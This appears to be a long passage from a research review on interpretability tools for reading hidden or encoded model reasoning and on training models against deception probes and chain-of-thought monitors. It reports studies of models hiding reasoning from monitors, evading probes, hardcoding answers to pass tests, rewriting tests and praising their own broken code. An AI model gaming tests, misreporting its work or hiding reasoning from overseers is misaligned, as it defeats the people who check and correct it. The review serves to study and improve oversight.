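*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with a stricter definition of success. It tested five Claude and GPT models, the newest being Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on problems that they could solve with a written chain of thought but not by answering directly. Each model had to solve the problem covertly while answering an unrelated question. An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, a monitor detected nothing, and the same model failed the problem both with no reasoning and with 400 filler tokens before the answer.

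The success rate was at most 11% for any combination of model and problem type, and zero for most combinations. Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with filler that it failed to solve covertly, and it solved none covertly that it failed to solve with filler. So for these models, silent computation over meaningless tokens is a more effective way to hide reasoning than disguising it in the text. Brauer and colleagues got good results from the logit lens on this kind of silent computation.

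The models did much better when they only had to hide a given sequence of numbers. Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without error, and the monitor generally missed such messages. Average accuracy across all sequence lengths rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, so this part of the skill seems to be improving.

Karpov's rates are low partly because some models refused to hide their reasoning and others ignored the instruction. A model that chose to hide its reasoning might do better than one that did so reluctantly on request. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra.

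### Measuring what a monitor misses

Both studies used a language model to judge whether a text looked suspicious. But strange text can be harmless, and well-disguised text looks normal. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking at what different readers can do with the text. One reader, the Receiver, knows the code. The other, the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Each answers a question with and without the text, and the improvement is the text's usable information for that reader:

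$$I = U(\text{with the text}) - U(\text{without it})$$

Here $U$ is the best score the reader can achieve, for instance its accuracy. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' improvements, usually as a share of the Receiver's:

$$\tilde{\Delta} = \frac{I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

If the text raises the accuracy of the Receiver (the informed reader) from 40% to 90% and that of the Sentinel (the monitor) from 40% to 50%, the gap is (50 − 10) / 50 = 0.8. A gap of 0 means that the Sentinel gains as much from the text as the Receiver, and a gap of 1 means that the Sentinel gains nothing. Anwar and colleagues use "steganographic" and "encoded" interchangeably, so a high gap doesn't imply that the text looks innocent.

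The gap depends on the question. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues encoded the words of reasoning about maths and science problems with a simple cipher that left numerals unchanged. The Receiver saw the original text, which simulated a reader who knows the code. When the question was about the problem's final answer, the gap was no larger than 0.15, even with every word encoded. In Carmen's case, a monitor can still find the 70 because 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70 remain readable among the scrambled words. When they wrote the numbers out as words before encoding them, the gap rose to 1.

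They then inserted remarks about being evaluated into some of the texts and asked whether a text contained one. This time the gap rose sharply as they encoded more of the words, even though the numbers were still readable. An overseer who had checked only that a monitor could follow the maths would have missed this. The measure is less reliable when a model deliberately does badly when tested as the Receiver, or when it acts on hidden information only later. If the Sentinel is a weaker model, a gap may also appear even when nothing is encoded.

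A gap shows that the text contains something the monitor can't use, and a decoder might show an overseer what it is. Researchers could also score the decoder by how much the gap shrinks when the monitor is given the decoded text as well. Anwar and colleagues did something similar with a model that rewrites the text, and nearly eliminated the gap on a coin-flipping task. Testing a decoder this way would need a further control, because the decoder could close the gap by solving the problem itself rather than reading the model's reasoning.

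### Why the plain meaning might be in the activations

To use an encoded step, a model has to connect it to what it knows. For example, to get from the cipher for "Sally Ride" to California, it has to link the scrambled letters to the astronaut. The easiest way may be to convert the cipher into the representation the model already uses for her name, reason with that, and encode the result just before writing it. If so, a decoder applied to the model's middle layers would recover ordinary concepts.

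Researchers had already found something like this in multilingual models, whose middle layers often represent text in a form close to English. An experiment by Anwar and colleagues gives similar evidence. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher and measured how well monitor models could extract a secret from its reasoning. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.1 itself as the monitor than with the more capable GPT-5. Models of the same family may share ways of interpreting a code, although GPT-5's stricter guardrails could also explain the difference. Activation oracles and NLAs start as copies of the target model, so they might share this advantage.

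### The test with a simple cipher

Fang and Marks fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1 distilled into Llama, to think in a cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed substitute, while still answering in English. They asked it 50 questions that need two intermediate steps, such as naming the capital of the birth state of America's first woman in space. The model has to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. It answered 72% of the questions correctly. The right person appeared in its encoded reasoning in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, so it was mostly reasoning rather than just producing scrambled text.

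They then applied the logit lens at every position of the encoded text. In the middle-to-late layers, the top token was often the English version of the word the model was about to finish writing in cipher, especially around layer 58. To recover the whole chain of thought, they took the top token at each position, dropped repeats and had a small language model rewrite the result as a readable paragraph. A larger model compared that paragraph with the true reasoning and scored the similarity from 0 to 10. The decoding never used the cipher's key or the original model.

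Fang and Marks show the scores in graphs and call the accuracy substantial. Decoding worked much better at layer 58 than at layer 40, and keeping only tokens above a confidence threshold improved the result significantly. For a question about the US president in 1905, the decoded text included "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City birth place" and, later, the right answer, Albany.

The small model that tidied up the fragments could have added facts, but the names in this example were already in the fragments. As a baseline, the graders also scored pairs of unrelated transcripts. This baseline is reasonably demanding because all 50 questions are about state capitals, so even unrelated transcripts have a lot in common.

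In a separate experiment that did not depend on reading out tokens, Fang and Marks compared the model's activation for a name such as "Sally Ride" in plain English with its activations during the encoded reasoning. The similarity peaked where the encoded text discussed that person. The model apparently represents her in much the same way whether it reads her name or writes it in cipher.

The encoded text is the reasoning here, so a decoder succeeds if it recovers that text in plain English. Text inversion is therefore not the problem it was for activation oracles. But the result doesn't show that the lens can find anything the model left out of the text. An overseer could also have broken this cipher without looking inside the model, so the test is useful mainly as evidence about codes that nobody knows how to break.

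### Will it work on other codes?

Fang and Marks acknowledge that their result may depend on how they trained the model. They translated the original model's English reasoning into cipher to make the training data, and they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights. The easiest way for the model to learn this may have been to keep reasoning in English and translate near the end, which is the pattern the lens showed. A code that emerged from reinforcement learning would have no English original. It could start as shorthand and drift until it no longer corresponded to any words.

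The choice of cipher also made the test easier. Guo et al. found in *All Code, No Thought* that frontier models reason accurately in well-known ciphers, including the one Fang and Marks used, but struggle in less common ones. Their accuracy in a cipher correlates with how often it appears in pretraining data. Models can reason worse in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately into English, so a model that can recover the plain meaning on request may not have it available while reasoning. This is partly reassuring, because a model that can't easily get from a code to its ordinary concepts may not be able to think in that code either. The codes that decoders can't read may therefore often be ones that models can't use.

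That reassurance wouldn't apply to a computation that doesn't require words, such as the count behind Sonnet's line breaks, which didn't show up in the Jacobian lens. A model could likewise track a hidden value in a form that it can use but that the output matrix doesn't turn into a word. Trained decoders have a similar problem. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can express it, and calls the latter verbalizability.

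Probes, which don't need to express anything, have had some success with hidden messages. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models to hide secrets in their output leaves traces that probes can detect. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to evade such probes, though well-chosen test data can still expose the hidden content. In both studies the model was passing on a secret it had been given, so neither shows whether a probe could follow reasoning.

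### What is missing for oracles and NLAs

Nobody appears to have published a test of an activation oracle or an NLA on encoded or steganographic reasoning. The closest experiment, by Karvonen and colleagues, gave the model encoded instructions but didn't require it to reason in the code. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces a wider set of tests for NLAs, covering secret words, misleading hints, fabricated results and maths solved without written steps, but not encoded reasoning.

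They asked Qwen3-8B to judge things such as the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read an NLA's descriptions of the model's activations than when it read the essay. This is encouraging because it shows that an NLA can bring out information that the model has but doesn't report.

Other results suggest that NLAs may do badly on encoded reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing note that a description can score well on reconstruction by repeating the text that produced the activation. If that text were in cipher, the description would be too. On the maths problems, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible solution method as training went on, although reconstruction kept improving.

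Steganographic reasoning should be even harder for both methods to read. The activations would presumably be mostly about tomatoes, so an NLA could reconstruct them fairly well without mentioning a 30, much as Chalnev's decoder left out the answers to simple sums. An oracle that relies on text inversion would also report tomatoes. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, oracles performed at or near chance on three tasks where recovering the text couldn't help. In one, an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, and it gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

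The models that learned the packing puzzle would be a good first test for decoders. The experimenters know the hidden value at every step, and the visible text is about something else, so a decoder couldn't score well by describing the text. The experimenters can also corrupt a value and check whether the decoder outputs the new one as the model carries the error forward.

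## How can a reader tell whether a decoded statement is true?

Anyone can check a decoded statement about a prompt by reading the prompt. A statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check because, outside experiments like the packing puzzle, nobody knows what that reasoning actually was. Several simple tests can expose an unreliable statement. To confirm one, a researcher usually has to change the prompt or an activation and see whether the model's answer changes as the statement implies.

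*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) distinguishes claims about the input, the activation and the whole computation. For Carmen's puzzles, a decoder might output that the text is about puzzles, that the activation contains a 30, or that the model added 30 to 40. A reader can verify only the first of these claims by reading the text.

There is also a limit on what any decoder can settle. Let $\pi$ stand for a possible run of the model, $X(\pi)$ for what a monitor would read from that run, and $A(\pi)$ for the claims that are true of it. A monitor that reads $x$ can settle only the claims that hold for every run that would have given the same reading:

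$$A_X(x) = \bigcap \{A(\pi) : X(\pi) = x\}$$

If a model would produce the same vector at the answer position whether it calculated 70 or remembered it, even a perfect decoder can't distinguish the two from that vector. Activations from more layers and positions rule out more of the possible explanations.

### Right theme, wrong details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the text that Opus had read. The text supported claims about a theme, such as Korean dynastic history, more often than it supported names or alleged quotations. The false claims were usually related to the topic. One description cited a Korean chronicle that never appeared in the text, which was about Korean historical records.

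The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims in the final description were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. The researchers therefore read NLA output for its themes and give a detail more weight when it recurs across tokens.

One likely reason for the wrong details is that the activation doesn't contain the right ones. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. After correction for guessing, the probes recovered specific facts only about 6% of the time and the general topic 18% of the time. A verbalizer that has learned to write detailed paragraphs presumably fills the gaps with plausible names.

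It isn't clear whether more training reduces false claims. In Anthropic's NLAs for Claude, the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026), unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

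These percentages overstate how much is false. The judge, another language model, marked a claim as unsupported unless the preceding text stated or implied it, so a correct claim about what the model was planning to write would count as unsupported. The descriptions also contained enough accurate information for a model that saw only a description to pick the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

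### Can the reconstructor catch a false claim?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to find false claims by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims that fit the topic hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were too noisy to check a single claim.

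Dingeto changed each claim to a false alternative and measured the drop in the reconstruction score:

$$\Delta r = r(z) - r(z')$$

Here $z$ is the original description, $z'$ is the description with one claim changed, and $r$ runs from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The descriptions came from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and scored 0.84 on average. Yet changing a claim made a difference of more than 0.05 in $r$ for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the score stayed high when the descriptions were paraphrased and collapsed when their content words were masked, so it seems to depend mostly on the gist of the description.

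Denamganaï used a reconstructor to choose between two descriptions of an activation, picking the one that gave a reconstruction closer to the original. This method picked the NLA's own description in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, and in 60.2% of comparisons with a copy that had one claim altered. The second result isn't clearly better than chance, because it comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points.

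This comparison assumes that the NLA's own description is true, which is doubtful. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted, the highest rate of the four. Many of the claims may have been false before they were altered, in which case the reconstructor was never given a true version.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, and that a wrong description can pass this test. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) give an extreme example. They warm-started an NLA on implausible statements. 99.3% of its statements were implausible, but it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as an ordinary NLA.

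Lek and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They show that the usual reward ignores some of the information in a description. If activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest expected error for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that the description could refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this down to east or west is informative, but the average of those two directions is zero, just as it was for all four. The expected error stays at 2 and the description earns nothing.

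Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that rules out north is now useful. Flow-NLA produced a smaller share of unsupported or contradicted claims than their own standard NLAs, down from 84% to 72% on Qwen, 78% to 61% on Gemma and 81% to 73% on Apertus, while the descriptions stayed about as useful for prediction. Most claims still failed the check, and the new reward isn't based on whether claims are true either.

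### When a decoder only recovers the text

Text inversion can produce statements that are true but reveal nothing about the model. A decoder that recovers the question and works out the answer itself will look accurate on any test whose answer a competent reader could infer from the text. It will be wrong when the target model makes a mistake or follows a hint, which is when an overseer most needs it to be accurate.

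Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, measure how far text inversion could explain a decoder's success. They train a separate model to rebuild the input text from the activation, then have an ordinary language model answer the test questions from the rebuilt text alone. If that model does as well as the decoder, the decoder's score is not evidence that the decoder conveyed anything beyond the input.

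Bauer and colleagues use several controls for activation oracles. They ask about reasoning that the target model hasn't written yet, as in their training data. They also give the oracle activations from identical tokens that follow different earlier text, which should produce different answers. In a swap test, they replace the activations with ones from a meaningfully different context. If the answer stays the same, it probably came from the question or from the oracle's tendencies.

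Passing the last two tests shows that the oracle uses the activations, but it may be using them only to recover the preceding text. That could be enough for it to give different answers for identical tokens.

A text-only baseline is more informative. Bauer and colleagues trained one on the same tasks as the oracle, giving it the preceding text instead of activations. In an early run it performed about as well as the oracle, but they aren't sure enough of the result to treat it as strong evidence. The baseline is a copy of the target model, so it can compute the same activations itself. If it matched the oracle on every task, a monitor could learn nothing more from oracles than from the text, though oracles could still show what a particular activation contains or how two models differ.

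The surest control is to test whether the decoder can recover information that exists only in the target model's weights. The hidden-word test does this, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version for NLAs. Three copies of a model, each trained to conceal a different word, processed the same text. A verbalizer trained on the original model produced three different answers, which text inversion can't explain. This is good evidence that the decoder can read more than the text, although any particular statement may still come from the text.

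### Confident answers and leading questions

Oracles word guesses as confidently as well-supported answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles about a request to bypass electronic locks, it gave a fabricated, unrelated explanation about memorable brand names.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026) tested whether any measure of confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. The study used four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters and the hidden-word test with 20 words, which gave 6,000 samples per oracle for each method.

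The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If an oracle is 80% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.20. AUROC here measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Each range covers the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
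| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| The probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A choice among the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't show whether its answer is true. For a model that was hiding "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement among its samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

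Choosing from a list works best because generic words such as "secret" and "password" no longer compete with the answer. But an investigator looking for an unknown goal has no such list. If a list omits the right answer, the method still picks a wrong one, and its confidence could be badly misleading.

For open questions, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among sampled answers, because this method's largest calibration error is smaller than that of the other methods that need no list. Ten samples give most of the benefit. Bauer and colleagues' agreement filter uses the same signal. But all the samples come from the same oracle and the same activations, so they can agree on an answer that the oracle's training made likely, regardless of what the activations contain.

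Agreement also doesn't show whether the question was a good one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question is leading, so it makes sense to ask the open question first and then try several wordings.

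Yes-or-no answers can also be biased. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen often default to "No". On a test for flattery, one oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but scoring it by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. A reader should therefore compare that preference with the oracle's preference on control activations, and give little weight to the answer itself.

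### Concepts that a decoder leaves out

Most of these checks apply to statements that a decoder makes, but a decoder can also fail to report something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) describes oracles with blind spots for particular words. The target models were versions of Qwen3-8B that hid "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". In the condition with the clearest results, a standard oracle named the hidden word 94% of the time. The oracles with blind spots named it 71% of the time when it was outside their blind spot and 35% of the time when it was inside.

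The information had reached these oracles, since a probe on their own late-layer activations could identify the hidden word far more often than the 20% expected by chance. When a target model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle with a blind spot for "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability but could still report "moon". The oracles were also often confident in a wrong word, so repeated sampling would not reveal the problem.

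The study covers only five words and one base model, so we don't know how common blind spots are. A reader can look for them by querying a second oracle with different training, or by testing the first one on a model known to contain the concept. Without such a test, the absence of deception from an oracle's output is only weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that some information can't be put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, may be unable to describe the trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it. Changing decoders might not help, because every decoder that starts as a copy of the model could have the same limitation. The researchers say this hasn't appeared to be a barrier in their audits so far, but an audit could easily miss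 such a gap if none of its other methods covered the same information.

### Private codes between verbalizer and reconstructor

A verbalizer and its reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which words stand for something other than what a human reader would take them to mean. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite the descriptions while keeping their ordinary meaning, by shuffling the paragraphs, paraphrasing the text or translating it into French. They then measured how much FVE fell when the reconstructor read the new version. If the information were in the exact wording or order, FVE should fall sharply.

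Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Summarizing them in two or three sentences or removing their contradictions lowered it substantially, but those changes also remove information. Denamganaï found similarly little damage from paraphrasing, only 2.1% as much as from replacing a description with one of another conversation.

However, this test can miss a code in which false statements stand for other information. Suppose that whenever the activation contains a 30, the verbalizer writes that the user is annoyed, and the reconstructor learns the connection. A French translation would still say the user is annoyed, so the reconstructor could still recover the 30 and the FVE would hardly change.

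Dingeto found codes of this sort in a synthetic setting where the true content of every activation was known. They developed in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto exposed them by replacing the original reconstructor with an independent one, trained without the verbalizer's output. Changing a coded claim lowered the score 53% to 89% of the time with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% of the time with the independent one, while the effect of changing true claims remained. The result shows that passing the paraphrase test isn't enough to rule out such codes, though it doesn't show that the released NLAs use them, because these were toy models.

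False claims that contradict each other may also carry useful information, even when they don't look like a deliberate code. In an example from Lek and colleagues, the text names a man called Grizzell, and the description gives his name as Ellis, then Gellell, then Ellzell. Each name is wrong, but together they suggest the spelling of the right one. This might partly explain why removing contradictions from a description makes reconstruction worse.

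### Checking one claim

Suppose a user pastes in some emails and asks a model to choose between two furniture suppliers, Alder and Birch. The model recommends Birch and writes only about price. An NLA's description of an activation from just before the recommendation includes the claim that the model favours Birch because the user's sister works there.

A reader can check the emails to see whether the sister works at Birch, but this doesn't test whether she influenced the recommendation. The model may have taken her into account even if she works at Alder and that detail is false.

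The reader should next run the NLA on the ten or so preceding tokens and check which claims recur. If seven descriptions mention the sister but only one contains the word "because", it is more credible that the model registered her job, but the claim about its motive gains little support. Researchers have validated recurrence as evidence only for claims about the input. For claims about reasoning, recurrence mainly helps the reader discard statements that appear only once, since the decoder can make the same mistake on neighbouring activations.

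A control prompt can test both the decoder and the model. The reader changes the emails so that the sister works at a bank, and keeps everything else the same. If she no longer appears in the descriptions as a reason to choose Birch, the NLA is responding to the emails, which text inversion would also explain. The model's recommendations are more informative. If it chooses Birch in 18 of 20 runs with the original emails and 9 of 20 with the new ones, her job probably affects the choice. This evidence about the reasoning doesn't depend on the NLA being right. Changing a number in an arithmetic problem tests a decoded step in the same way. But the test doesn't show where in the computation her job mattered, or that favouritism was the reason. The reason might instead have been that the user could get better service from Birch.

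Editing and steering tests the content of the activation more directly. The reader changes "the user's sister" to "a stranger" in the description, runs both versions through the reconstructor, and adds the difference to the model's activation at that token. It is better not to edit the suppliers' names, because adding "Alder" could itself make the model more likely to write "Alder". As a control, the reader makes an equally small edit to an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the chairs. If only the edit about the sister makes Birch less likely, that supports the claim about reasoning. If nothing changes, the claim could still be true, since even the couplet edit worked only about half the time.

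The last step is to check the statement with a method that doesn't rely on a verbalizer. A probe trained on other prompts could check whether the activation represents a personal connection. Dingeto's results suggest that probes are useful but fallible. On Pythia-160M, a very small model, a probe separated an NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.96 when the model had extra training to keep the relevant content readable. A probe can confirm only that the information is present. An attribution graph, like the one for the rigged calculator, can also estimate whether that information influenced the recommendation.

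These checks may support only part of the claim. If the descriptions keep mentioning the sister and the probe detects the connection, but neither the control prompt nor the steering changes the recommendation, the reader can report that the model represented where she works, but not that it chose Birch because of her.

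## Would training against a decoder teach a model to hide its activations?

Nobody appears to have trained a model against an NLA or an activation oracle at scale, so the best evidence comes from experiments with probes. In the most relevant study, penalising models using a deception probe mostly taught them to change what they wrote. Their activations also drifted until the probe no longer detected deception, but this happened with or without the penalty. A decoder could therefore stop detecting a behaviour during training even if nobody trained the model against the decoder.

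### What the penalty rewards

Suppose developers are training a coding model and subtract points whenever a detector finds signs of cheating in its activations. The detector could be a probe, or a decoder whose text another model grades. The reward for an answer $y$ is

$$R(y) = T(y) - \lambda D(y)$$

where $T$ is the reward for the task, $D$ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A cheating model can earn more by giving up the cheating, by representing it in a way the detector doesn't recognise, or by writing something that lowers the detector's score. The table uses invented numbers for a problem where an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time and a cheat always passes.

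| What the model does | Average $T$ | $D$ | Reward at $\lambda = 0$ | Reward at $\lambda = 1$ | Reward at $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Cheats openly | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| Cheats and writes a justification | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Cheats with activations the detector doesn't recognise | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

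When the penalty weight $\lambda$ is 1, honest work gets a higher reward than open cheating but a lower one than either disguised form. When $\lambda$ exceeds 3, honest work also gets a higher reward than cheating with a justification, because the detector still scores that form of cheating slightly higher than honest work. No penalty can deter a cheat that gets the same detector score as an honest attempt.

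A behaviour that would earn more reward is only a danger if training can find it. Developers mostly train language models with policy gradient methods, which sample several answers and make the better-scoring ones more likely. The detector's score depends on the model's weights $\theta$ as well as on the answer, since the same words can produce different activations in a different model. The full gradient of the average reward therefore has two terms:

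$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta D_\theta(y)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives the answer $y$. The first term makes high-reward answers more likely. The second would change the activations behind an answer so that the detector gave the same words a lower score. Policy gradient methods normally compute only the first term, because they treat the reward as a fixed number for each finished answer and so never compare different activations behind the same answer. The penalty should therefore push the model towards different text without directly pushing it to hide its activations.

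This protection depends on the training method, because passing gradients through the detector adds the second term. SIM-CoT does something similar for a benign purpose, since correcting its decoder's text also adjusts the vectors that the decoder reads. Coconut and CODI learn from gradients that pass through their continuous thoughts, so adding a detector's score to their loss and passing gradients through the detector would change those thoughts directly. The reassuring results for ordinary models may not apply to models that reason in vectors, where overseers most need decoders.

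### What happened with a deception probe

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained language models on short Python problems that were easy to cheat on. They rewarded the model for passing a test case included in the prompt, and withheld other tests to check whether the code worked.

In one problem, the model had to write a function for the sum of the cubes of the first $n$ odd numbers. The visible test checked that the answer for $n = 2$ was 28. The correct formula is $n^2(2n^2 - 1)$, but a function that returns 28 for every input also passes.

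The researchers wanted to discourage deception without knowing in advance what form it would take, so they trained their probe on ordinary chat. A model stated something true or false, such as that the sky is green. The next message asked whether the model had responded truthfully, and the researchers supplied the reply "Yes". They trained a linear probe to detect from the activation at "Yes" whether that reply was a lie. The reply was the same either way, so the probe had to use what the model represented about its earlier statement. They trained one version of the probe on simple facts and another on a mix of existing deception datasets. They report that the probes also detected deception well on the Python problems.

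Training rewarded the models for passing the visible test and penalized them according to the probe's score. It also applied a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. To find out what a model had learned, the researchers ran the probe on its activations and on the original model's activations for the same text.

| Outcome | Does the code cheat? | Probe score on the trained model | Probe score on the original model |
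|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Low | Low |
| Blatant deception | Yes | High | High |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Low | High |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | Low | Low |

When training produces obfuscated activations, the original model still represents the text as deceptive but the trained model doesn't, so the change must be inside the model. If training instead produces an obfuscated policy, the text itself lowers the probe's score, even in a model never trained against the probe.

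*The Obfuscation Atlas* attributes obfuscated activations to drift during reinforcement learning, which occurred with or without a penalty. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies, as expected from the gradient argument. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the drift as a change of belief. A model that keeps earning reward for returning 28 may come to treat this as a legitimate solution, and then no longer represent "Yes, I responded truthfully" as a lie. If so, even a perfect decoder would show that the model considers its code acceptable, and an overseer would find no signs of guilt.

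The obfuscated policies took several forms. Gemma 3 12B wrote a function that returned 0, then praised its own answer at length and gave it a score of 100. A larger Gemma model wrote that returning the expected value directly is common practice. Llama 3 70B described its code as "a hack to pass a single test case" and offered to write a proper function. This last case is partly a success, since the probe was meant to detect deception and the model had stopped deceiving the user. But a developer who wanted working code would need to penalise the cheating itself.

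Taufeeque and colleagues found that increasing either the probe penalty or the KL penalty made honest models more common, and that a KL weight of 0.1 produced them reliably. When both penalties were high enough, the models performed about as well as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

A standard result about KL penalties helps explain why the two work well together. With a KL weight of $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

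$$\frac{\pi(\text{cheat})}{\pi(\text{honest})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{cheat})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})}\; e^{(R_{\text{cheat}} - R_{\text{honest}})/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. Take a problem that the model can't solve honestly, and use the invented scores from earlier with $\lambda$ at 1. The cheat with a justification earns 0.7 and a failed honest attempt earns −0.1, a difference of 0.8. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training can multiply the odds of cheating by $e^8$, or about 3,000. The cheat then becomes the more likely answer only if the original model would have written it at least once for every 3,000 honest attempts, which rules out most answers stuffed with praise. With $\beta$ at 0.01 the factor is $e^{80}$, and how rare the cheat was at the start hardly matters. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the difference in reward and so makes the factor smaller. The real experiments may scale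 their rewards differently, so the calculation explains only the direction of the effect.

These results are encouraging for using detectors in training, but the setting was favourable. The problems were short, and researchers could use hidden tests to tell which models were honest. Taufeeque and colleagues say that ruling out an obfuscated policy takes proper validation. On a long task with no hidden tests, an honest policy and an obfuscated one would both give low probe scores. The KL penalty also compares word probabilities, not activations, so it limits drift only indirectly. Developers who want reinforcement learning to change a model a lot may also be unwilling to keep it so close to where it started.

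### Penalising the written reasoning

The best-known result on training against a monitor is about text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised an OpenAI model for what it wrote in its chain of thought. The model had to make failing software tests pass. The prompt told it not to edit the tests, but the researchers deliberately left it able to do so. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed once they undid the model's edits to them.

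Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat and described the cheating in its chain of thought. About halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the chain of thought caught almost every case. When the researchers also penalized the model for triggering the monitor, it cheated less and solved more problems properly. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the chain of thought discussed which files to look at, and the model then rewrote a test so that it always passed.

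In the probe study's terms, this is an obfuscated policy. The monitor's score depended on the model's words, which policy gradient training is good at changing. The model could leave out its plan partly because editing a test takes little reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect more complex cheating to be harder for a model to carry out without writing about it.

Baker and colleagues also compared the two models by giving each up to 32 attempts and keeping the first solution that a monitor approved. Early in training, the penalised model gave more genuine solutions than the other model and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, cheating among its accepted solutions began to rise quickly, while the other model's stayed low. A developer who could see this rise would stop training when it began. Baker and colleagues could see it only because they had designed the task to make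 cheating easy to detect. They recommend leaving the chain of thought out of the reward.

Avoiding direct penalties may not be enough, because pressure on a model's answers can also change its reasoning. Another group trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles where it had to work out whether an object activates a detector. They penalised the word "detector" in the explanation accompanying the answer but did not grade the chain of thought. In some runs the word disappeared from the chain of thought as well.

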